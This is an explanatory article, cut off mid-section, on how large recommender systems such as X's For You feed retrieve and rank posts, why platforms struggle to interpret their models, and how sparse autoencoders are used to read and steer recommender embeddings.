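# Interpretability and control of large recommender systems, and optimising them for social welfare

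## How a recommender system decides what people see

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a very large stock of posts, videos, news articles or products. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) give the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. They consider such tools necessary because people produce far more content each day than anyone could sort through. Meta ranks a separate Facebook Feed for each of more than two billion users, most of whom have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session.

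Most recommender systems choose items by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The software predicts how a given person will respond to each item and puts the items with the best predicted responses at the top. The company decides which responses count as best, and much of the argument about recommenders is about that decision.

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because the company has published its code. Twitter released much of its pipeline in March 2023, the first very large platform to do so in such detail. X followed with an update in 2025, a rebuilt system in January 2026 and additions in May. On August 13, 2026, it published its production code and the numbers it uses for ranking, which made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources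 Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. All outside accounts of X's feed therefore describe the published system.

### From millions of posts to a few thousand

When someone opens X's For You feed, a request goes to a service called Home Mixer. It first fetches the viewer's recent likes, replies and shares, the accounts they follow, and the posts X has already served them. It then collects candidates, which are items retrieved as possible recommendations but not yet ranked. X (2026) names two main sources of candidates in the guide to its code. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from accounts the viewer follows. A second system, Phoenix, searches for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

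Phoenix could not run a large model over millions of posts each time somebody opens the app, so it first makes a faster comparison using embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that represent users and items inside the model. One network produces an embedding from the viewer's features and history, and another produces one for each post. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. If the lists had only two entries, a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.3) would give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.18 and would probably not be selected. Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody assigns a meaning to their entries. Training sets them to whatever values make the comparison work, so an entry might track an interest in football, or it might not match any concept that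 has a name.

The number of posts retrieved per request has changed with the code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives roughly 1,500 for the 2023 system, and Bekavac and Mayer give about 1,700 for the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the code with the help of AI, gives a few thousand for August 2026. Home Mixer then removes duplicates, posts past an age limit, posts the viewer has already seen or written, posts from blocked or muted authors, and posts containing words the viewer has muted. A post that retrieval misses cannot be shown in response to that request, however well it would have scored later.

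### Predicting the response

The remaining candidates go to the ranking model, which is trained to predict how a given user will respond to each one. In X's current system, this model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence using attention, a mechanism that lets each element draw on others. Here the sequence is the user's engagement history followed by the candidate posts.

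X restricts the model's attention so that each candidate post can draw on the viewer's history but not on the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whichever posts are in its batch, which makes scores easier to reuse. Home Mixer stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and a viewer who refreshes within that time may get a feed built from the stored scores without a new run of the model. Because the model scores each post independently, the scores don't account for repetition, such as when the five best posts all make the same joke, so separate rules have to handle it afterwards.

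For each post, the output is a list of probabilities. The May 2026 guide lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile, watching the video, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are amounts rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post.

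### The value formula

A feed needs a single order, so something has to turn each list of predictions into one number. On X this is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

This is the value formula. Take two invented posts. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like from this viewer, 0.01 of a reply and 0.001 of a report. For post B the figures are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.002. Let a like count 1, a reply 10 and a report −100:

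- A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.10
- B: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 − 100 × 0.002 = 0.15

With a reply weight of 10, B goes first. If the weight is lowered to 1 and the posts, viewer and predictions stay the same, A scores 0.01, B scores −0.12, and A goes first. B is more likely to start a conversation and also more likely to offend. A better model would estimate those two chances more accurately, but it would not show which post should go first. Li and Gao make the same distinction, treating the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment.

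X's own judgments as of August 2026 are on record. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), went through the published configuration:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Other sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
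| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. The number of likes or reports a post has already collected does not enter the sum. Social Media Today presented the weights as points per action, and users soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code the day after the release to correct this. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so with a small weight reports would have no effect on anyone's feed.

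The ratio between two weights still determines how much of one predicted reaction offsets another. Under the weights X chose, if the predicted chance of a report rises by 0.001, the post's score falls by 0.234, and its predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 0.468 to make up for it. Li and Gao add that any weighted sum allows such trade-offs, whatever the weights, so a post that almost nobody will reply to can still reach the top if its predicted chances of quick likes and reposts are high enough.

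Some of the judgments are quite specific. X in effect values a conversation between two people who follow each other four times as much as an ordinary one. In the August code, a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5, but the weight is 20 if the post is original and the viewer and its author follow each other.

Platforms tend to adjust these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the first release. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like (13.5 against 0.5), and by August 2026 the ratio had fallen to 10. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps, while the weight for a like stood at 0.708. The post is a user's AI-assisted reading of the code, so it is a weaker source than the code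 itself.

### Rules after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that the August code makes after computing the weighted sum and before settling the order of posts. The code first moves negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks those posts below all the others but keeps their order relative to each other. Next, it can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that newcomers have some chance of being seen.

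Then comes a penalty for repetition. The code multiplies the score of each further post by the same author by

(1 − floor) × decayᵏ + floor

where k is the number of that author's posts already counted. Mintlify, a documentation site, reproduces this rule from the code of early 2026, and the August settings are 0.5 for the decay and 0.25 for the floor. An author's first post therefore keeps its full score, the second 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 and the fourth about 34, and no post falls below a quarter. After that, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose 25 per cent of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. The last adjustment works on roughly the top 150 posts and trades score against similarity, to keep near-copies apart. One setting governs the trade. At 1 only the score would matter, at 0 only variety, and X has it at 0.65.

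Home Mixer keeps the best 50 posts. A separate visibility system checks them for problems such as spam, violence and malicious links, and lets each post through, puts it behind a warning or drops it. Posts by people the viewer follows skip 26 of the checks. The reasoning is that a spam detector tuned to catch nearly everything will also catch innocent posts, and that hiding an innocent post does less harm if the viewer doesn't follow its author. About 35 posts reach the screen. The advertising module can still rearrange them so that ads appear only next to suitable posts.

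In 2023 the whole sequence ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average, by Twitter's own account.

### What the system records

The system logs which posts appeared and which ones the viewer liked, replied to, lingered on or muted. At the next request, it reads the new entries as part of the viewer's history, so an evening spent on cooking videos can change the next day's candidates without any change to the model.

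The system also uses the log to train the model. Each time the feed shows a post, the log gains an example containing the viewer's history at that moment, the post, and the actions the viewer did or did not take. Training compares the predicted probabilities with what happened and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. Over many examples, the predictions come to match how viewers respond to the posts the system selected, since the log contains no responses to posts that were never shown.

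Companies also have to decide which behaviour to count. Antipov reports that X lets a user's negative reaction affect ranking only if the post appeared in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less influence than expected for its size. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect training or moderation by other routes.

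A log of one version of the feed does not show how people would have behaved under another, so platforms run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system. A company unsure whether to give replies a weight of 10 or 1 would assign each value to a random group and compare the groups after some days or weeks. X's code is set up for such tests. Some of its settings for new authors depend on the viewer's experimental group, and a number of features are included but switched off. Random assignment shows what a change caused, but the company must still choose the measure on which to compare the groups. If it chooses engagement, the test will favour the weights that raise engagement.

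### From hand-built features to large transformers

The outline of the pipeline has hardly changed since 2023, but the ranking at its centre has. In the first published system, as Li and Gao describe it, a simple statistical model called the Light Ranker thinned out the candidates, and a neural network called the Heavy Ranker scored the rest using several thousand features. A feature is one piece of information about the viewer, the author or the post, such as whether the author has a verified account or what the post seems to be about. Engineers devised and named these features and built the systems to compute them.

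The 2025 update introduced Grok, the large language model made by X's sister company xAI. Bekavac and Mayer found that X used it to moderate, label and rank posts. The release left out Grok's prompts and weights, which was one reason their audit was repeatedly blocked. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. The January 2026 release showed that X had replaced the old ranker with the transformer from Grok-1, an openly released language model, adapted to predict engagement instead of words.

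In May, X added a version that outsiders can run from retrieval to ranking. X calls it a "mini" model, and it has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. The same release included Grox, a set of classifiers that use the content of posts to detect spam, assign categories and enforce policy. The August release also included the code X uses to train and serve the production model.

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The claim about features concerns the inputs to the transformer, which now learns what is relevant from the sequence of a user's past actions. X reports that this has made its data pipelines and servers much simpler. The claim about heuristics is harder to reconcile with the August code. Although the forecasts are now learned, people still make roughly the same judgments by hand, setting the weights, the 0.75 for strangers, the bonus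 for mutual follows and the limit of 1,000 followers.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a group of models that predict which content a user will find relevant and valuable. On Meta's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and with its advertising system.

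This makes it more pressing to know what such a model has learned. In 2023, an engineer looking into an odd recommendation could at least start from a list of named inputs, even if several thousand of them passed through a neural network. With Phoenix, the engineer starts from a history of actions and some long lists of unlabelled numbers. Any recommender of this kind therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the platform can understand the model well enough to explain in human terms why it gave post B a 0.03 chance of a reply. The second is whether the platform can change the feed as intended with a new weight or rule, without large unwanted effects. The third is what the system should aim for, which understanding and control would not settle. In the example of the two posts, everyone can follow the arithmetic, and anyone with access to the configuration can change the reply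 weight in a minute, but someone still has to decide whether A or B should come first.

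## Why platforms struggle to explain what their models do

Interpretability is the ability to say in human terms what a model has learned and why it gave an output. An engineer at X could trace every multiplication behind a predicted 0.03 chance of a reply, but the trace would be enormously long, and no step would be labelled as a topic, a mood or a friendship. Companies lack interpretability for several reasons, some to do with the models and others with the many programs, datasets and people around them. Outsiders understand even less because companies withhold much of what they do know.

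### Numbers without labels

Looking for one entry per interest in an embedding is usually no use, because the same short list has to hold many interests at once. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, describe a user's embedding as a blend of "behavioral modes", which are patterns such as "dog lover" or "new parent":

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

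Here u is the user's embedding, each d is the average embedding of behaviour typical of one mode, and each w is that mode's share of the user's behaviour. Most shares are zero.

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with dog lovers at (1, 0), new parents at (0, 1) and gardeners at (0.5, 0.5). A user who is 70 per cent dog lover and 30 per cent new parent would be at (0.7, 0.3), but so would one who is 40 per cent dog lover and 60 per cent gardener. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the user has a baby. Longer embeddings have the same problem if there are more modes than entries, because even unrelated modes then have to share directions. This way of combining modes holds on average for embeddings that average a user's actions. For transformers it is a hypothesis, which Kozaczuk and colleagues, all at Amazon, tested on embeddings from two real datasets. Some researchers hope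 to separate the modes with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a few active features. Without such a step, the Amazon group writes, it is hard to tell why a system made a particular recommendation, or to audit what an embedding contains about a person.

Engineers have tools for explaining single predictions. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and perturbation changes an input and records how the output changes. An engineer might delete the cooking videos from a viewer's history and find that the predicted chance of a reply to some post drops from 0.03 to 0.01. The videos evidently mattered for that viewer and that post, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether the model had picked up an interest in food, in short videos or in arguing about cooking, or what effect the same deletion would have for another viewer. *Monosemanticity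 in Recommender Systems* (2026) states that such methods give insight into individual predictions but typically not into the meaning of the embedding space.

### More than a thousand models

Instagram had more than 1,000 models in production when Meta (2025) described its engineers' efforts to keep track of them, so explaining one model would not explain the whole app. Models order the comments under a post, pick out the important notifications and suggest whom to tag. Each of these features has its own retrieval and ranking stages, and engineers constantly run experimental variants of each stage. Product teams kept their own lists of what was running, if they kept any. When something broke, the engineer on call had to find the model's owner and ask what the model was for. Instagram also had no common definition of a good prediction, so quality problems went unnoticed.

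Meta then built a central registry and a health check based on two measures. Calibration is the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate, so a model that predicts 200 clicks when users make 100 scores 2 instead of the ideal 1. Normalized entropy measures how well the model separates cases where people act from cases where they don't, and a model that scores 1 does no better than always guessing the average rate. A model counts as stable only if all its predictions stay within healthy ranges on both measures. Teams found previously hidden faults this way, but the check measures only accuracy. A model that predicts replies can pass whether it has learned to predict friendly replies or angry ones, because both count equally as replies.

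The parts of a system also affect each other. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that this didn't necessarily mean two to four times the audience. Doubling a post's score from 0.10 to 0.20 gets it into the feed if the cut-off is 0.15, but not if it is 0.25. The cut-off varies between viewers, and people's reactions to the promoted post affect later rankings. Narayanan thought only Twitter could know the real gain, and only if it had run an A/B test.

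Meta (2026) described the industry's retrieval systems as small services "stitched together", with neural networks integrated inconsistently, and announced SilverTorch, a unified system with fewer parts. Fewer connections between parts should make some faults easier to locate, but merging the parts does not explain what the numbers inside them represent.

### Data that engineers could not trace

Companies have had trouble saying even which data their systems use. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business team wrote in an internal memo that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They compared the problem to getting ink back into a bottle after pouring it into a lake. They concluded that Facebook could not confidently promise regulators that it would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. The technology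 news site Motherboard obtained the memo and published parts of it.

The engineers wrote the memo about personal data in the advertising business, with privacy law in mind. It did not describe how the News Feed ranks posts. Facebook disputed the conclusions that others drew from it. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the memo left out the company's extensive processes and controls, and so could not demonstrate a breach of the law. Company representatives conceded that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data.

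Two Facebook engineers gave similar testimony in March 2022, in a lawsuit over the mishandling of users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A court-appointed expert asked what personal data about 55 of the company's subsystems might hold. The Intercept (2022) reported from the transcript that the engineering director Eugene Zarashaw replied that no single person could answer, and that it would take a significant team effort. A Meta spokesperson said it was unsurprising that one engineer would not know where all user data was. That is a fair reply, and Zarashaw's words suggest that the answer could be found with enough work. However, when the expert asked how to find the systems holding data that machines had inferred about users, which would include user embeddings, Zarashaw did not know.

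Meta has since built software that traces data through its systems, which Meta (2025) illustrates with the religion field in Facebook Dating. The software compares values where they enter a system with values where they leave it. If "Atheist" goes in and "Atheist" comes out, it rates the link as firm. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, it rates the link as low-confidence, and human reviewers have to judge it. For AI models, it reads the settings of each training run to identify which datasets and features were used. Cataloguing millions of data assets beforehand took several years, and in January 2025 Meta was still extending the coverage. Even complete coverage would trace data only as far as a model's input. Meta could establish that a model had received somebody's religion, but not how the model had used it, or whether another model had inferred it from the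 posts that person likes.

### Effects that people and models produce together

Some properties of a feed depend on more than the model. Twitter encountered this in a study of political content that it published in October 2021, a year before Elon Musk bought the company.

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a purely chronological timeline. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts, which had the ranked timeline. The Conversation puts the groups at 11.6 million and 46.5 million users. The researchers took posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, between April 1 and August 15, 2020. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. Their measure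 amounts to this:

amplification = (share reached with ranking ÷ share reached without it) − 1

If a party's posts reached 3 per cent of users with ranking and 2 per cent of users without it, the amplification would be 50 per cent.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than the largest on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country. Among American news outlets, the right had at most a small advantage, and the pattern depended on which ratings of the outlets' politics the study used.

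When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This can be consistent with the difference they found between parties, because politicians' audiences overlap. If ranking brings two politicians 100 extra readers each, their party gains 200 readers when these are all different people, but only 100 when both politicians gain the same readers. So even before considering causes, whether the algorithm "favours the right" depends partly on how one adds up the readers.

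The experiment could not show what caused the pattern. Users in the chronological group still saw posts shared by people with ranked timelines, so the groups were never fully separate and the measured differences are probably smaller than the true effect. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking changed in response to the experiment. Twitter said it had identified what was happening, but that the reason was much harder to establish because the pattern was "a product of the interactions between people and the platform". Rumman Chowdhury, who presented the research for the company, made the same distinction in a post that appears in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’* (2021).

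Huszár and colleagues mention that parties may use Twitter differently. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, offered another explanation for X's newer feed in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argued that a model trained on engagement learns to show content that provokes reactions. Because populist and right-wing accounts provoke a disproportionate share of reactions, he said, the model can favour those accounts without anyone programming a bias. This mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann offered it as expert opinion and did not test it. It also does not fit well with the low amplification of far-right parties in 2020, although X has rebuilt the feed since then.

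Twitter considered amplification a problem if it came from how the company had built the algorithm rather than from how people interacted with it. That distinction is hard to draw for a learned ranker, because training builds the model from people's interactions. Twitter said it needed to investigate further to find the root causes. By the spring of 2023, the company under Musk had fired its algorithmic transparency team, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Later field experiments have examined whether such amplification changes people's opinions.

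### Auditing X from the outside

Outsiders know less about X's recommender system than X does, and in November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer published a list of what they could not find out. Their audit covers the code X released in 2025, in the older of its two repositories. They did not analyse the separate repository X opened in January 2026, so their findings may not apply to the present system.

The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through it from the timeline that users see. They first listed components that X had publicly described as live or new, such as Grok and the verification tiers. Then they started at the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component, setting aside anything that the running pipeline could not reach. For what remained, they traced every signal upstream until they found its origin or its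 path led outside the released code. Finally, they sorted the components into four tiers and recorded each path that led outside the release as a dead-end.

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
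| Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post |
| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into retrieval |

One of their examples is a reply by a paying subscriber that X might show to a viewer who does not follow the author. The public code removes the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. The ranking model takes in the author's paid status from an outside database, but X did not release the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that status counts. The code then combines the model's fifteen predictions in the usual weighted sum. If X uses the defaults it published, it multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which reduces the score to 56 per cent of its original value.

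The release contains 30 weights, all with a default of zero. With those values every post would score zero, so X must have supplied the real ones from somewhere else. An outsider could see which reactions the system predicts, but not which ones raise a post's score.

The missing weights are one of 13 dead-ends. Others include both ranking models, the producer of Grok's labels, and the switches that determine whether the Grok layer runs. Another 36 missing settings looked like dead-ends but belonged to 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer reaches. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code was reachable, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had dropped. Some readers of the code made a similar mistake soon after the 2023 release, when they concluded that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, traced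 the lines they cited to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product.

An outside audit can establish what X withheld but not what X itself fails to understand, because the auditors had no access to the company's engineers, models or live settings. X clearly had the weights it withheld, since it needs them to run a feed, and in August 2026 it published production weights for its newer system. It is less clear whether X knows how much paid status influences a post's score. X could measure this by scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off, but the audit does not show whether it has done so. European law may give vetted researchers more access to such evidence.

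Grok's labels involve both kinds of ignorance. In the 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 annotations to a post, including whether it is spam or low quality, how much it resembles "slop", and its political inclination. A comment in the code describes the political label as a metric with no effect on recommendations, and the auditors found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The release doesn't define these terms, and the feed's code receives only the resulting labels. X could publish the prompts, but if a prompt doesn't define slop, the label depends on how the model interprets the word, and X may have no written criterion to disclose. Bekavac and Mayer add that running the model again on the same post may produce a different label.

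### Whether A/B tests make understanding unnecessary

A platform doesn't need to understand its models to choose between two finished versions on an agreed measure. A randomised test can measure the effect of a change however many models are involved. If a new weight on replies raises retention and reduces reports, the company can adopt it without examining any embeddings. Narayanan's question about the subscribers' audience is of this type, and a test would answer it better than any study of the code.

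A test covers only the versions that somebody has built. If each of 30 weights could take three values, there would be about 200 trillion combinations. The result for one combination is a poor guide to the others unless someone understands what caused it.

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Instead of suppressing posts from repeat offenders, the feed was spreading them, increasing views by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), the engineers could not find the root cause, and watched the surge fade and return until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Meta blamed a software bug and denied any meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. Although the effect appeared in monitoring rather than in an A/B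 test, the engineers, like Twitter's researchers, had measured an effect they could not explain. The fault was apparently in ordinary software, so a better map of how the system's parts fit together might have helped them more than reading the model's embeddings.

A test can miss rare harms. Suppose a serious harm affects one user in 100,000 during a test, and a new version doubles the rate. With a million users in each group, the company would expect 10 cases with the old version and 20 with the new one. If the versions were equally safe, chance alone would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. This assumes that the company recognises every case.

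Slow effects are also hard to measure. A test of a few weeks may end before users' habits change or authors learn which posts the feed ranks highly. Twitter kept its chronological group for years, but that group read posts by the same politicians as users with ranked feeds. If ranking had led those politicians to write angrier posts, both groups would have seen them, and comparing the groups would have missed much of the change.

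A test also can't reveal an outcome that nobody measures. To compare the parties' reach on Twitter, someone had to label politicians by party and count their readers. Huszár and colleagues did this in what they call the first systematic study of the question, using data from about four years after Twitter set up its chronological group. In the 2023 code, Messing found that Twitter was sending its experimentation platform a set of metrics about Musk's experience of the site, and that it kept similar metrics for prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter could therefore have noticed if a change to the feed reduced the reach of any of them, but it would have needed another metric to notice if the change made life harder for people trying to stop drinking.

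## Reading and steering the model's internal features

A ranking model may have learned a pattern that nobody at the company measures, such as the habits of people who are trying to stop drinking. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns in a recommender's embeddings. They also use them for steering, which means changing a model's output by raising or lowering an internal feature. Such a feature is a number the autoencoder computes, unlike the named inputs engineers built for Twitter's 2023 ranker.

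### Why one number has several meanings

An embedding often has to represent more concepts than it has entries, but its entries would be hard to interpret even if there were enough for every concept. Applying the same rotation to all the embeddings in X's retrieval system would change their entries but leave every score the same. The system can therefore produce the right scores without a separate entry for horror films or for popularity.

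Take an invented film service whose embeddings have two entries and represent four concepts as directions:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Horror | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Romance | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Popular films | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Obscure films | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A user with 0.5 units of horror and 1 unit of popular films would be at

0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.0, −0.5)

The 1.0 in the first entry is the sum of 0.4 from horror and 0.6 from popularity. Recovering those two parts from the total requires knowing the four directions, and in a real model nobody knows them in advance.

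### How a sparse autoencoder separates the meanings

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large number of embeddings. It rewrites each embedding as a longer list that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, used a version with these steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

a = TopK(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

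Here x is the embedding, a list of n numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each of m features, and m is usually several times n. The terms b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving z, which holds one raw value per feature. TopK keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero, which gives a, the list of activations. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation.

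Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original entries and the rebuilt ones. Since only k features can describe each user, the error is smallest when the directions match patterns that recur across many users. The training data contain no genre labels.

In the film example, let the rows of W_enc be the four directions, the offsets be zero and k = 2. The raw value for horror is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and for popular films it is 0.6 × 1.0 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) = 1.0. Romance and obscure films have negative raw values, so ReLU sets them to zero. Decoding the two remaining activations recovers (1.0, −0.5) exactly.

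In practice, autoencoders don't reconstruct a model's internal values exactly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) replaced TopK with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. With the penalty they chose, about 102 of 2,048 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction captured 96 per cent of the variation in the model's internal values. When they tripled the penalty, only nine features were active, and the reconstruction captured 68 per cent of the variation.

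A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. To check features against known patterns, Kozaczuk and colleagues defined 75 "behavioral modes" and had a language model write purchase histories for about 100,000 invented shoppers. They trained a transformer recommender on the histories and an autoencoder on the resulting user embeddings. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes (97 per cent), compared with 59 per cent for the best older method they tried. In a related test on simpler embeddings, the autoencoder often split one mode across several features, and the features matched the modes well only after the researchers merged near-duplicates.

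The test somewhat favours the autoencoder, because each invented shopper had two to six modes plus some noise, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. But it does answer a criticism from earlier work on language models, which found that autoencoders with random, frozen decoders could score as well as fully trained ones. Kozaczuk and colleagues tried a close variant, and it matched the fully trained autoencoder only when the embeddings were very short.

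### Finding the feature for a concept

Training produces numbered features without names. Klenitskiy and colleagues looked for features that matched genres by correlating each feature's activation with whether the film belonged to a given genre. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. The best feature for horror reached 0.71 and the best for crime 0.29. Over all genres, the best features averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single entries of the original model. Some features were narrower than any genre label in the data, including one for Japanese anime and one for the *Star Wars* series, although the recommender had learned only from the order in which people rated films.

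Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, measured purity, the share of a feature's most strongly activating items that carry its label. In their simpler recommender, the top 50 films for the horror feature were all horror films, but only 48 per cent of the top 50 for the animation feature were animated. Purity covers only the top items, so a pure feature may still miss most of its genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues therefore also checked how often a feature was active when its genre was present, which was 89 per cent of the time for horror and 34 per cent for crime.

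Popularity is harder to isolate because people who watch popular films differ in other ways too. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, created artificial users who had chosen only from the most popular tenth of items, and others who had chosen only from the least popular tenth. They then compared each feature's activations in the two groups using Cohen's d:

d = (μ_pop − μ_unpop) ÷ √((σ²_pop + σ²_unpop) ÷ 2)

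Here μ is the feature's average activation in a group and σ its standard deviation. If a feature averages 3 for the fans of popular items and 1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d is 2. A large positive d marks a popularity feature, and a large negative d marks a feature for obscure items. Among real users, the ten with the highest activation on the strongest popularity feature had, as expected, chosen more popular items than the median user.

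### Changing one feature

To steer a recommender, a researcher changes an activation, decodes the list into a new embedding and ranks the items again. Suppose the film service has a blockbuster at (0.6, −0.8) and a horror film at (0.8, 0.6). For the user at (1.0, −0.5), the blockbuster scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and the horror film 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the service lowers the popularity activation from 1.0 to 0.2, the decoded embedding becomes

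0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.52, 0.14)

The blockbuster now scores 0.2 and the horror film still scores 0.5, so the horror film moves to first place. The horror film's score stays the same because the directions for horror and popularity are at right angles. In a real model many directions overlap, so changing one feature also changes the scores of items that have little to do with it.

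Four papers from 2025 and 2026 tested steering on public data. Klenitskiy and colleagues used small transformers, as did Ahmadov and Mansoury. Spišák and colleagues compared a linear model, ELSA, with a neural network, MultVAE. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* used matrix factorisation, which learns one embedding per user and one per item, and multiplies a user's embedding by an item's to get a score.

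| Paper | Data used for steering | Numbers per embedding | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Films, music | 64 | 2,048 |
| Spišák and colleagues | Films | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | Films, beers, restaurants | 64 | 2,048 to 8,192 |
| *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* | Amazon fashion products | 20 | 50 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues set a genre's feature to values from −10 to 10 and recorded the top ten films for each user. The genre's share of those films rose steadily with the value, from almost none to a large majority. Raising the fantasy feature also increased the number of adventure films, and raising the children's feature reduced the number of drama and crime films. They measured accuracy with NDCG, which is higher when the item a user chose next appears near the top of the list. For settings between −2 and 2, NDCG mostly fell by less than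 10 per cent. Beyond 5 in either direction, it could fall much further. Substituting the reconstruction for the original values lowered NDCG from 0.100 to 0.098 even before any steering.

**Tags.** Spišák and colleagues mixed a chosen feature into the user's profile:

ã = (1 − α)ā + αe_j

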